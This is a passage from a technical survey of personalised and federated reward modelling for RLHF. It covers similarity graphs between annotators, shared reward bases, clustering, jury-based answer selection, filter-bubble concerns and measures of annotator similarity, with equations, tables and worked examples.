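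Xu and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why members of a group ended up alike without talking to each other, and they attribute it to symmetry. If swapping two agents leaves the network unchanged, and the agents also have the same ideal, noise and curvature of loss, their models have the same long-run distribution. They call this condition data-topology compatibility and prove that small departures from it cause only proportionally small differences between members of a group. In 120 simulations with such departures, the groups stayed distinct and both advantages persisted. For this to work with annotators, those who are alike would have to occupy matching positions in the network, and a designer could arrange that only by already knowing who was alike.

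### Shrinking differences or merging models

The squared penalty multiplies every difference by the same factor, so it never makes two different models identical. The alternative is to penalise the distance itself:

$$\sum_i L_i(\theta_i) + \gamma\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\,\|\theta_i - \theta_j\|$$

In the two-annotator example, this version moves each model a distance γ towards the other, and the models merge if they meet. The table shows the difference that remains between them when γ = 1.

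| Difference between the two estimates | After the squared penalty | After the unsquared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 8 |

The unsquared penalty can therefore sort annotators into clusters without anyone choosing the number of clusters in advance. It also limits the damage from a wrong edge, because its pull is the same however far apart the two annotators are. With v = 1 and ideals of ±2, the expected error is about 1.89, compared with 2.33 for the squared penalty. With ideals of ±10, the errors are about 2 and 45. The unsquared penalty is slightly worse for similar annotators, with an error of 0.73 instead of 0.67 when the ideals are ±0.5.

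In *Networked Federated Learning*, SarcheshmehPour, Tian and colleagues (2021) study a general family of such penalties, which they call generalised total variation. They give conditions on the data and the graph under which the unsquared version does nearly as well as a method that knows the true clusters. Their algorithm needs only messages between neighbours and takes about as much computation as training the models separately. It can also include someone who has provided no usable data. Their loss is zero for every model, so the neighbours determine which model that person gets. A new annotator could therefore start with a reward model before judging anything.

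Clusters can also emerge approximately under the squared penalty. Jung (2024), in *Analysis of Total Variation Minimization for Clustered Federated Learning*, proved a bound on how far the models in a cluster C can spread around their average. In the notation used here, it is

$$\sum_{i \in C}\|\theta_i - \bar\theta_C\|^2 \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\gamma\lambda_2} + \frac{2b\,(\|w\|^2 + R^2)}{\lambda_2}$$

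where θ̄_C is the cluster's average model, ε is the total loss if all its members used one common model w, b is the total weight of the edges leaving the cluster, and R is a limit on the size of the models outside it. The number λ₂ measures how well the links inside the cluster hold it together. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the cluster's own Laplacian.

Suppose that ten annotators all have a true reward gap of 1 and no links outside the group. Even the correct model has an average loss of 0.58 per comparison because people's choices are noisy, so ε is about 5.8 if each annotator has made one comparison. With γ = 1 and a link of weight 1 between every pair, λ₂ is 10, and the bound limits the typical distance from the cluster's average to 0.34. If the same ten annotators are linked in a line, λ₂ is about 0.1 and the limit rises to 3.4. That is too wide to be useful, so a few links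 between like-minded annotators are not enough for this guarantee.

Stronger coupling reduces the part of the bound that depends on ε but not the part that depends on outside links. Jung also points out that the bound does not indicate whether the cluster's average model is correct. Ten annotators can have nearly identical models that are all wrong in the same way.

### Learning the graph together with the models

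So far, the edge weights have come from outside. Zantedeschi, Bellet and Tommasi (2019), in *Fully Decentralized Joint Learning of Personalized Models and Collaboration Graphs*, call this a severe limitation, because a suitable graph is often not available. They treat the weights as further unknowns in the objective and alternate between two steps:

1. With the graph fixed, each user improves their own model using their own data and their neighbours' models.
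2. With the models fixed, each user contacts a few randomly chosen users, asks for their current models, losses and total link weights, and adjusts the weights between them.

Each user's model is a weighted combination of simple predictors that everyone shares. Each update adds one predictor, so messages about the models can be short. Reward models could work the same way, with each annotator learning personal weights for a shared set of existing reward functions.

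The second step lowers the weight of the link between two users when their models are far apart or fit their data badly. This alone could remove every link, so the objective includes a term that favours keeping each user linked to at least one other. Another term controls how many links remain.

Zantedeschi and colleagues tested the method on four datasets split by user, with 23 to 190 users each. Each cell below gives two average accuracies in per cent, first for linear models and then for combinations of simple predictors.

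| Dataset | One shared model | Separate models, no sharing | Separate models, learned graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone activity | 93.6 / 94.3 | 92.7 / 93.2 | 96.9 / 95.6 |
| Vehicle sensors | 87.1 / 88.0 | 90.4 / 90.6 | 91.5 / 91.0 |
| Computer buyers | 62.2 / 69.2 | 60.7 / 66.6 | 69.1 / 73.6 |
| Schools | 57.1 / 70.0 | 70.4 / 70.7 | 71.8 / 72.5 |

The learned graph did best in every case. Its lead over the better alternative ranged from about half a percentage point to seven points. The largest gains were on the task with computer buyers, which is probably the closest of the four to predicting what people want. But these figures are averages over users, so they could hide losses for a minority, as in the example with mismatched pairs.

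Learning the graph and the models together can reinforce early mistakes. Once two annotators are linked, their models move closer, which makes the link look more justified. With γ = 1, a squared distance of 16 between two estimates shrinks to about 1.8. The loss values provide some protection, because a model that has moved away from its annotator's choices has a higher loss, which lowers the link's weight. Noise also makes small differences hard to detect. In the two-annotator example with v = 1, the expected squared distance between the two estimates is 3 if the ideals are ±0.5 and 2 if they are identical.

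Because the reward models and the graph depend on each other, the joint problem can have several solutions. It is convex in either one when the other is fixed, but not in both together. Optimising them in turn leads to a local optimum, and a different starting graph might give annotators different neighbours and reward models.

Wan and Vlaski (2026), in *Decentralized Multitask Learning over Learned Task Graphs*, avoid the feedback by estimating the graph only once, before coupled training begins. All participants first train alone. They then compare parameters with their possible neighbours, whom the method assumes they already know, and estimate the edge weights from how the parameters vary together. The statistical model treats each parameter as independent evidence about the same graph, so the estimation error falls as models gain more parameters relative to the number of participants.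 The error also falls as the step size used in the first phase shrinks.

The assumption that one graph fits all parameters looks doubtful for reward models. Two annotators might agree about politeness and disagree about religion, so the parameters for each subject would need different graphs. The weights were also harder to estimate in networks with a few highly connected hubs, even when the average number of links was the same.

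Wan and Vlaski bound the damage from using an estimated Laplacian Λ̂ in place of the true one, Λ. If θ* is the solution under the true graph and θ̂ the solution under the estimate, then

$$\frac{\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|}{\|\theta^*\|} \le \frac{\gamma\,\|\hat\Lambda - \Lambda\|}{\nu + \gamma\lambda_{\min}(\hat\Lambda)}$$

Here ν is the smallest curvature of anyone's loss and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the estimated Laplacian. In the two-annotator example, suppose the true graph has no link and the estimate contains one of weight 1. With γ = 1, the bound allows the solution to change by up to twice its size. The actual change is two thirds of that size, because the models move from ±d to ±d/3. The bound is loose, but it correctly shows that the harm depends on the coupling as well as on the error in the graph.

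In simulations with ten agents and linear models, coupled training with the learned graph was more accurate than training each agent alone, and its accuracy approached that of training with the true graph when the first phase used small steps. These simulations don't show what would happen if no single graph described how the agents were related.

### Comparing reward functions instead of parameters

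Vanhaesebrouck and colleagues note that two different sets of parameters can give similar predictions. In *Laplacian Kernelized Bandit*, Wu and Amini (2026) penalise the distance between users' reward functions rather than between the functions' parameters. They study a bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly offers an item to a user and receives a noisy numerical rating. The algorithm has to try unfamiliar items often enough to learn while still choosing good ones.

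Their penalty adds a graph term like the one above to a second term, with weight ρ, that keeps each reward function simple. They proved that this is equivalent to learning one function of both the user and the item, in which the similarity between two rated items is

$$K\big((x,u),(x',u')\big) = \big[(\Lambda + \rho I)^{-1}\big]_{u,u'}\,K_x(x,x')$$

K_x measures how alike the items x and x′ are, and the matrix in brackets measures how closely the graph relates users u and u′. For two users with a link of weight 1, the method assigns their reward functions a correlation of 1/(1 + ρ), which is 0.5 when ρ is 1 and 0.91 when ρ is 0.1. Information also travels between users who are not directly linked. If three users form a chain and ρ is 1, the users at the ends have a correlation of 0.2.

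Wu and Amini measure success by regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best item. Their bound on regret depends on an effective dimension, which is roughly the number of distinct clusters of users rather than the number of users. When users are very similar and each gives only a few ratings, the joint method could still learn where separate learners would make almost no progress.

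The bound assumes that linked users are similar. A wrong edge increases the penalty of the true reward functions, which increases the exploration the theory requires. In nine simulated settings with 20 users each, the method matched or outperformed most alternatives, but the algorithm was given the graph and ran on one central computer. It also learned from numerical ratings, so the guarantees don't directly apply to choices between two responses.

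### What the guarantees assume about the loss

A loss is convex if it never curves downwards, and strongly convex if its curvature never falls below some positive number, ν. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex if the reward is linear in the parameters, but it is not strongly convex. Its curvature with respect to the reward gap is 0.25 when the gap is 0, 0.018 when the gap is 4 and 0.00005 when the gap is 10. No positive ν works without an added penalty or a limit on the parameters, although Wan and Vlaski describe logistic losses as commonly meeting their curvature condition.

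This matters for annotators who have made only a few choices. If an annotator picks A over B all four times, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite, and training on those choices alone never settles. With a link to a neighbour whose model stays at 0, and with γ set to 1, the gap settles at about 1.04, which predicts A 74% of the time. But if everyone in a connected part of the graph always picks A, all the gaps can grow together without increasing the penalty on their differences. The usual remedy is to add a small penalty, (λ/2)‖θᵢ‖², to each annotator's loss. This guarantees a curvature of at least λ but also pulls every model towards indifference.

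The table shows which guarantees cover an unregularised Bradley-Terry loss when the reward is linear in the parameters.

| Source | What the guarantee covers | What it requires | Covers Bradley-Terry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanhaesebrouck and colleagues | Smoothing models that annotators trained alone | A finite trained model for each annotator with data | Not if an annotator's choices are one-sided |
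| Vanhaesebrouck and colleagues | Joint training on a given graph | Convex loss | Yes, if a best solution exists |
| Zantedeschi and colleagues | Training on a fixed graph | Convex loss and limited parameters | Yes, with a limit on the parameters |
| SarcheshmehPour and colleagues | Error under the unsquared penalty | Smooth, convex loss and suitable data and graph | Only if the data and graph qualify |
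| Jung | Spread within a cluster | Non-negative loss | Yes |
| Wan and Vlaski | Coupled training on a learned graph | Strongly convex loss | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Lower loss than training alone or sharing one model | Quadratic loss with positive curvature | No |

Zantedeschi and colleagues also proved that the graph step converges faster, with the error shrinking by a constant factor with each update, if the term controlling the links is strongly convex. A developer can choose that term freely, so this condition does not restrict the reward model.

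Neural reward models usually have non-convex losses, which rules out most of these guarantees. Jung's bound still applies, but only to the exact minimum of the objective, which training may never reach. If annotators train their models alone and then smooth them, the smoothing also still converges, because it does not depend on the loss. But the smoothed models may be useless, since two networks can compute the same rewards with their internal units in a different order, and averaging their parameters would damage both. Annotators can avoid these problems by sharing a frozen network and training only its final linear layer. The parameters then have the same meaning for everyone, and the Bradley-Terry loss is convex again.

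Xu and colleagues trained neural networks on two standard collections of labelled images. Each agent had 2,000 images, and agents in the same group saw similar proportions of each class. On average, predictions differed more between groups than within them in all three runs of each completed experiment. This suggests that the structure of the network connecting the agents can shape what neural models learn. However, sorting images has a right answer, which may not be true of choosing between two kinds of comfort.

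## What are the alternatives to a similarity graph?

Annotators who have made only a few comparisons need a similarity graph most, but it is hardest to build for them because they give little evidence of which other annotators they resemble. Several methods personalise reward models without estimating how alike each pair of annotators is. Some combine a few shared reward functions in different proportions for each annotator, some sort annotators into clusters, and others link annotators through the responses they have judged. Nearly all these methods were designed for comparisons held in one place, so adapting them to local data means working out what each client would have to send.

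### Shared reward functions with personal weights

Suppose two numbers describe any reply to the grieving user: how warm it is and how religious it is. Response A scores 0.5 for warmth and 2 for religion, and response B scores 1 for warmth and 0 for religion. An annotator who gives warmth a weight of 1 and religion a weight of 0.5 values A at 1.5 and B at 1, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that they pick A 62% of the time. Another annotator, with weights of 1 and −0.5, values A at −0.5 and B at 1, so the model predicts that they pick A 18% of the time. The two annotators rank the responses in opposite orders, although their reward models differ only in the weight on religion.

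In general, annotator i's reward model is

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\, v_k(x,y)$$

where the K functions v_k, called reward bases, are the same for everyone and the weights w_ik are personal. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, takes this factorisation from a method called LoRe, which fits the bases and all the weights together by making the recorded choices as probable as possible. After that, a new annotator needs only K weights. Freedman cites evidence that ten comparisons can be enough to estimate them. The bases that emerge from training may not correspond to anything as easy to name as warmth.

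Annotators with opposite views can help each other under this arrangement. Both people in the example provide evidence about which responses are religious, but a similarity graph would leave them unlinked and lose that information. LoRe requires each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, so it would need one basis that rewards religious content and another that penalises it. Freedman allows negative weights, so one basis is enough.

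*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) builds on an older idea in psychology, that each person has an ideal point and prefers whichever option is closer to it. The method learns K prototype ideal points and represents each annotator's ideal point as a weighted average of them. Suppose only length mattered and the prototypes were 100 and 500 words. An annotator with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 would have an ideal of 200 words, and would prefer a 150-word answer to a 400-word one. Nobody could have an ideal of 700 words, because an average cannot lie outside the range of the prototypes. In another version of PAL, the ideal point depends on the prompt and the score depends on the angle between the response and the ideal point. That version is the formula above in different notation, with one basis for each prototype.

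Chen and colleagues report that a small network on top of an existing model's features was about as accurate as much larger reward models. They also complain that many datasets contain little disagreement to learn from, because rigid instructions to annotators removed it.

The choice of K partly determines whose disagreements the model can represent. If religion divides 40% of annotators and animal welfare matters to only 3%, a model with too few bases will represent religion and leave out animal welfare. No choice of weights will then give those 3% a reward model that reflects their concern for animal welfare.

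### Can a minority borrow from the majority?

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, apply the same factorisation to groups. They build on MaxMin-RLHF, which fits a separate reward model to each group and then trains one policy to maximise the lowest group's reward. A small group's reward model may be too inaccurate for this to help. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore write the parameters of group u as

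$$\theta_u = B\,w_u$$

where B is a matrix with d rows and K columns that all groups share, d is the number of features describing a response, and w_u holds the group's K weights.

They state that the error in a group's reward model then shrinks like √(d/N), where N is the total number of comparisons from everyone. With separate models it shrinks like √(d/N_u), where N_u is the number of comparisons from that group. For a minority that supplied 100 comparisons out of 10,000, the new bound is about ten times smaller. The bound cannot be right as stated, because it would imply that even a group that had made a single comparison gets an accurate reward model, when the weights w_u can come only from the group's own choices.

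Sharing bases can reduce the number of parameters that must be learned from the minority's data alone. With 768 features and two bases, a separate model has to learn 768 parameters from the minority's 100 comparisons. The shared version learns 1,536 from all 10,000 comparisons and only two from the minority's 100. This reduction requires more groups than bases. If there are two groups and two bases, B can hold one group's parameters in each column, so the factorisation doesn't constrain them and the best fit is the same as training the groups separately. Mukherjee and colleagues tested two groups with K = 2 and K = 16, so any advantage must have come from the training process or from other parts of the network that the groups shared.

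Their sample-complexity theorem gives a number of comparisons that is enough to bring the lowest group's outcome within ε of the best achievable. This number grows like 1/ε² or 1/Δ⁴, whichever is larger. Δ is the gap in entropy, a measure of randomness, between the worst-off group's ideal policy and the next closest group's, so halving Δ can require 16 times as many comparisons. But this part of the theorem assumes that the worst-off group always has the most random ideal policy. That is not true in general, because who is worst off also depends on the overall level of each group's rewards, which does not affect its ideal policy.

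The experiments used simulated preferences. In a film-review task, the majority wanted short text, while the minority gave positivity a weight of 70% and brevity 30%. In a school mathematics task, both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%, but the majority otherwise wanted brevity and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations. The table shows the minority's average score under each method.

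| Minority's share of the data | Film reviews, separate / shared | Mathematics, separate / shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 / 0.687 | 0.239 / 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 / 0.690 | 0.137 / 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 / 0.706 | 0.194 / 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | 0.317 / 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 / 0.725 | 0.296 / 0.270 |
| Trained on the true rewards | 0.808 | 0.415 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was very small. In the mathematics task, sharing did worse than separate training once the minority reached 15%, although Mukherjee and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms MaxMin-RLHF. Its score also fell from 0.310 to 0.270 as the minority's share grew. More minority data should not leave the minority worse off, so some of these differences probably come from variation between training runs.

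### Keeping the personal part on the client

The factorisation suits federated learning well. Let V stand for the parameters of the shared bases. Each round could work as follows:

1. The server sends V to the clients.
2. Each client fits its own weights wᵢ to its own comparisons, with V fixed.
3. Each client adjusts V to fit its comparisons better, with wᵢ fixed, and returns the adjusted V.
4. The server averages the results.

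Without a server, neighbours could average V by gossip. Consensus would then be the right goal for V, because the annotators' disagreements would remain in their individual weights.

Keeping the weights local does not keep them secret, however. If V is a matrix that multiplies a frozen network's features φ, client i's gradient is

$$\nabla_V L_i = -\,w_i\, g_i^{\top}, \qquad g_i = \sum_j (1-p_j)\big(\phi(y_j^+) - \phi(y_j^-)\big)$$

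where pⱼ is the probability the model gives to the annotator's actual choice in comparison j. Every column of this matrix is a multiple of wᵢ. A server that receives the gradient can therefore read off the annotator's relative weights, apart from an overall sign. In the example above, it would learn that one person weighs warmth and religion in the same direction and the other weighs them in opposite directions.

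*Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026) presents pFedDPO, a method designed for distributed data from the start. It is different from the similarly named FedPDPO. Each client has a copy of a shared language model and a private low-rank adapter. In every round, the client trains both on its own comparisons with DPO, then uploads only the change in the shared model. The server averages the changes from all the clients.

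This loses the bandwidth savings that clients usually get from sending only small adapters. Clients could recover the savings by freezing the language model and training two adapters, one shared and one private.

In the earlier example with two annotators at +1 and −1, a shared model at 0 with private adjustments of +1 and −1 would suit both perfectly, but each annotator could get the same result by training alone. pFedDPO's objective does not penalise large adapters, so a client with few comparisons can fit its own noise. Each client in the experiments had 120 comparisons, while the adapter for a single 768 × 768 matrix has 12,288 parameters at the default setting. A penalty on the adapter's size would play the same role as the coupling strength γ in a similarity graph.

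Jiang and Sarkar's convergence bound replaces κ² in Jiang's FedDPO bound with the smaller heterogeneity that the adapters cannot capture, and adds an error term for adapters that have not finished training. Because it relies on Jiang's proof, it inherits the invalid step described earlier.

Their main test used the same set-up as Jiang's experiments on the Stanford Human Preferences data. Accuracy averaged about 80%, ranging from 75% to 85% across clients. Jiang and Sarkar describe this as comparable to federated DPO without adapters, so personalisation reduced the gradient norm but did not clearly improve predictions. They also measured accuracy on the training comparisons, where a high score could come from memorising a client's answers rather than learning its preferences.

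### Sorting annotators into clusters

A cluster method learns K reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices. Annotators share a whole model within a cluster and little or nothing between clusters, which are the two extremes of the trade-off between noise and bias. An annotator whose preferences fall between two clusters still gets the model of only one.

Assigning someone to a cluster takes far less data than training a reward model. Suppose one cluster's model gives each of a person's 50 answers a probability of 0.7, and another cluster's model gives each a probability of 0.6. Together, the 50 answers are (0.7/0.6)⁵⁰, or about 2,200, times as probable under the first model. With four answers, the ratio is only about 1.9.

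*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a method called PREC, which learns from "good" or "bad" labels on short recordings of a robot's movement. PREC first trains a shared encoder to predict how the robot's state will change. This step uses no labels, so mistaken labels cannot distort the encoder. PREC then alternates between assigning users to clusters and retraining each cluster's reward model. Each user also counts slightly towards the other clusters, which stops a cluster with very few members from overfitting.

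Kim and colleagues simulated 30 users who gave different weights to three qualities, such as stability and energy efficiency. With 50 labels per user and five clusters, PREC's clusters had a silhouette score of 0.54, where 1 means perfectly separated groups. The best alternative, which fitted a model to each user and then clustered the users, scored 0.27. With only two clusters, the scores were 0.64 and 0.62. Policies trained for three or five clusters also gave users better results than one pooled policy or a separate policy for each user. This mostly held when the researchers corrupted up to 28% of the labels. On the four-legged Ant robot, average satisfaction was 0.47, but the worst-off 30% of users averaged 0.17.

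Evidence from real annotators is much weaker. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, learned a list of 16 numbers, called an embedding, for each of 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They grouped people with similar embeddings into two clusters and trained a reward model for each cluster. A single model predicted 52.1% of held-out choices, and the two cluster models predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. Guessing would get 50%, and the paper gives no margins of error.

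The clusters may be accidental. The highest similarity Shashidhar and colleagues list for an earlier run, which used embeddings of eight numbers, is 0.80. The most similar pair among 21 random lists of eight numbers would typically score about the same. These annotators also came from the dataset in which people met to agree on standards, so there may have been few differences to find. Even clear clusters would not show that their members share values.

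### Linking annotators through responses

Collaborative filtering, the technique behind many recommender systems, predicts someone's preferences from those of people who judged the same items. If annotators 1 and 2 have judged none of the same responses but each overlaps with annotator 3, information can still pass from 1 to 2 through 3. CoPL applies this idea to reward models by building a network that joins annotators to the responses they have judged.

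Building that network requires the full table of which annotator judged which response, and how. Replacing each response with a code number would hide the text but not the choices, and a server that had proposed the responses could match the codes to the text. A local version could share a list of numbers for each response and keep each annotator's own list on their device. Collaborative filtering would then become another form of shared features with personal weights, and would lose the direct links between annotators.

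The next table compares what each method would require clients to send. "Pooled" means the researchers tested the method only with all the data in one place.

| Method | What would leave the client | What could stay | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL, LoRe-style bases, SharedRep-RLHF | Changes to the shared features | Personal or group weights | Pooled |
| pFedDPO | Changes to the whole shared model | Private adapter | Five simulated clients |
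| Shashidhar and colleagues | Changes to the reward models and the annotator's embedding, or its cluster | Individual choices | Pooled |
| PREC | Changes to the encoder and to cluster reward models | Recordings and labels | Pooled |
| CoPL | Who judged which response, and how | Little of the raw feedback | Pooled |

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) removes a different kind of information, the record of which annotator made which comparison. Its method learns shared directions of preference without that record, then adapts to a new user from a few questions. This could help when a developer may collect annotators' choices but not their names. The choices still have to be in one place, and the tests covered simulated control tasks rather than language.

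### From reward models to answers

Separate reward models change the answers people receive only once a developer uses them to train or steer a language model. The most direct approach is to fine-tune one policy per person. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that this need not be too expensive, citing a system that serves thousands of adapters from a single graphics processor. A cheaper option is to generate several responses with one shared model and return the one that the person's own reward model scores highest. This requires no further training and can run on the person's device.

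A few policies may be easier to approve than thousands. Kim and colleagues give the example of powered exoskeletons, which American regulators treat as medical devices that need software validation and clinical evaluation. A manufacturer could validate five policies but probably not a different one for every patient. PREC therefore lets the deployer set the number of clusters.

Freedman instead uses the personal reward models as a jury that chooses one answer for everybody. Sorensen and colleagues had earlier described the general idea of combining a reward function for each juror with a rule for weighing the jurors' interests. In Freedman's version, a language model proposes several answers, each juror's reward model ranks them and a voting rule picks the winner. She prefers instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer that the fewest jurors rank first. Adding a near-copy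 of an existing answer does not change the result under this rule, but it can under the Borda count.

To test the pipeline, Freedman simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries by giving them different weights on six moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and purity. Twenty comparisons per person were enough to order 86% to 91% of pairs of answers correctly. Juries of 30 then voted on questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of the nine combinations of century and question. When the jurors came from all three centuries, the rules agreed on only one of the three questions. On gender equality, instant-runoff and plurality voting most often chose one answer, while the Borda count and a rule based on pairwise majorities chose another. The test assumed that six known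 concerns explain everyone's preferences, so it illustrates the procedure but doesn't show how well it would work with real people.

Clients could vote without their reward models leaving their devices. A server could send them candidate answers and receive a ranking from each, but every answer would then have to wait for the clients' devices. A minority can lose under a jury of clients, just as it can under a pooled reward model. The advantage of a jury is that anyone who can see the rankings can check who lost and how the rule produced that outcome.

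### Better predictions may not mean better answers

Researchers usually judge personalised reward models by how often they predict which of two responses an annotator chose. But on the Pref-LaMP benchmark, this accuracy hardly predicted the quality of the personalised text produced with the models' help. One possible reason is that accuracy weights every pair equally, while a system that picks the best of many responses depends on the top of the ranking. For example, a reward model that ranks 100 responses perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first, gets 99 of 4,950 pairs wrong. Its accuracy is 98%, but a system that picks its top-ranked response will select the worst one.

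Accuracy is often low as well. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the strongest general model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76% in every domain, though newer models may do better. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that several trained reward models' scores correlated with human ratings of personalised responses at only about 0.3. The raters agreed only moderately with one another, and the paper acknowledges that the best judge would be the user each response was written for.

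With personalisation, a person with typical preferences and few comparisons may get a noisier model than the pooled one. This weakens Gârbacea's claim that personalisation helps people with unusual preferences without making anyone else worse off. In the robot experiments, separate policies for each user did worse than policies shared within clusters.

### Could personalisation reinforce people's existing views?

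A model that learns what someone likes to hear may keep repeating it. Gârbacea warns that personalised systems could create filter bubbles, in which people rarely meet opposing views, and could keep people's values from changing by removing the experiences that lead them to reconsider. If everyone receives a different account of events, people may also lack the shared facts that public debate needs.

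A single model for everyone has the opposite problem, because it can make people's writing more alike. Gârbacea cites a study in which heavy use of language models was followed by a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people's writing and the language models they use influence each other. In this model, all the language models converge on the same distribution unless they are personalised, in which case each writer and their language model can settle into a separate pattern. This supports the claim that personalisation preserves variety, but critics call a stable personal pattern a filter bubble.

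Gârbacea proposes bounded personalisation, in which systems would freely adapt tone, length and technical level but keep factual accuracy and safety the same for everyone. Value-laden subjects fall in between, and personalising them would require transparency, user control and protection against reinforcing harmful patterns. She also suggests requiring some diversity of viewpoints, and notes that many people, if asked, would say they don't want to be trapped in a filter bubble.

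These bounds are clearest for the least important disagreements. Few people would object if one user got shorter answers than another, but annotators with conflicting values disagree mostly about the subjects in the middle category. Someone has to decide which religious or political differences a model may adapt to, which again raises the question of whose judgement prevails.

Freedman's pipeline addresses the narrower problem of values that change over time. It recruits new jurors at intervals, fits their weights to the existing bases and drops the oldest jurors. If the population's values shift by at most δ per interval and the jury covers the last ω intervals, out-of-date jurors add at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the distance between the jury's values and the population's. Covering fewer intervals reduces this error but leaves fewer jurors to represent the population. New jurors also cannot express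 a concern missing from the original bases.

Local training makes bounds harder to enforce, because an auditor cannot inspect a reward model that stays on someone's phone. A server could still enforce them by rejecting inaccurate or dangerous candidates first and letting the private reward model choose among the rest. The user would keep control of their own preferences, but whoever ran the server would still set the bounds.

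## How is the similarity of two annotators measured?

A similarity graph needs a weight for every pair of annotators it links, and Vanhaesebrouck and colleagues left open how to estimate those weights in general. A developer can compare what two annotators chose, who they are, what they say they value, or what models trained on their choices have learned. Each measure requires annotators to disclose different information.

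| Measure | What each annotator discloses | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Raw or chance-corrected agreement | Choices on shared items | Enough items that both have judged |
| Correlation of ratings | Ratings of shared items | Enough items that both have rated |
| Shared demographics | Personal details | Nothing |
| Values questionnaire | Answers about what matters to them | The same questions for everyone |
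| Distance or cosine between models | All the parameters, or the changes in them | Models with the same structure |
| Loss on another annotator's choices | A model, or the loss that someone else's model makes | An exchange between each pair |
| Agreement on probe items | Their model's choices on public items | A common set of probes |
| Learned embeddings | A short list of numbers | Embeddings learned together |

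### Agreement on shared items

Raw agreement, pₒ, is the share of shared items on which two annotators make the same choice. Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator chose independently at their usual rates. When the two responses in each comparison appear in random order, pₑ is about one half, so agreement on 7 of 10 items gives a kappa of 0.4. The correction matters more when one answer is much more common than the other. If two annotators each label 90% of responses safe, chance alone gives 82% agreement, so actual agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17.

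Ten items are too few for a reliable estimate. If two annotators agree on 7 of 10 items, the 95% confidence interval for their agreement rate is about 0.35 to 0.93, which corresponds to a kappa between −0.30 and 0.87. They could agree almost always or disagree more often than not. If they agree on 70 of 100 items, the interval for raw agreement narrows to 0.60–0.79.

For numerical ratings, the usual measure is the correlation over the items that both people rated:

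$$\text{corr}(a,b) = \frac{\sum_k (a_k - \bar a)(b_k - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (a_k - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (b_k - \bar b)^2}}$$

Correlation does not depend on how generous annotators are or how much of the scale they use. For example, an annotator who rates three responses 90, 70 and 50 has a correlation of 1 with one who rates them 60, 55 and 50. On small samples, correlation is no more precise than kappa. A correlation of 0.6 over ten items has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.89.

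Most pairs of annotators have judged fewer than ten of the same items. If two people each judge 50 items drawn at random from 10,000, they share 50 × 50/10,000 = 0.25 items on average, and 78% of pairs share none. Each would have to judge about 316 items to share ten on average, and 1,000 to share 100. A developer could instead give everyone the same 50 items, but then the reward models would have only those 50 items to learn from.

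Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *CoPL*, simulated an even sparser case, in which each of 10,000 users judged 8 or 16 pairs of responses from a pool of 25,993. With 8 judgements each, only about one pair of users in 400 has a comparison in common. A typical user shares a comparison with about 25 others, but one shared comparison is almost no evidence of how similar two users are, so the method relies on indirect links.

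### Profiles and questionnaires

Demographic similarity is usually the share of recorded attributes on which two people match. Two annotators from the same country and age group who differ in religion and education would score 0.5 if those were the only four attributes recorded. The measure can be calculated before anyone has judged anything, but it does not use people's judgements, and it depends on which attributes the developer records.

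A developer can ask people directly how important they consider values such as honesty, tradition and kindness, then compare two people's answers by distance or correlation. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) infer similar information from comparisons. People report which of two courses of action better serves each named value and which they prefer overall. The method then learns a score for each value and groups people by the weights they give the values, which add up to 1. It can therefore separate a disagreement about which response is kinder from one about how much kindness matters, although it assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means.

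They measure how far two sets of preferences differ by their discordance, the share of a set S of pairs that the two rank differently:

$$d_S(i,j) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b)\in S}\mathbf{1}\big[i \text{ and } j \text{ rank } a \text{ and } b \text{ differently}\big]$$

This is one minus raw agreement, so the result depends on which pairs are in S. For example, if one response in every pair is both kinder and more honest, an annotator who weights honesty at 0.6 and kindness at 0.4 never disagrees with one who weights honesty at 0.4 and kindness at 0.6.

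### Comparing parameters

Two annotators' models can be compared even if the annotators labelled no items in common. The simplest measure is the distance between the models' parameters, ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖, where a smaller distance means greater similarity.

Distance can mislead because noisier annotators get smaller weights. Suppose again that reward models weigh warmth and religious content. One annotator has weights of 2 and 1, and a second has weights of 1 and 0.5. They have the same priorities, but when two responses differ only by one unit of warmth, the first annotator picks the warmer one 88% of the time and the second only 73%. A third annotator, who dislikes religious content, has weights of 1 and −0.5. The distance from the second annotator is 1.12 to the first and 1.00 to the third, so by this measure the second is more similar to the third, even though they disagree about religious content.

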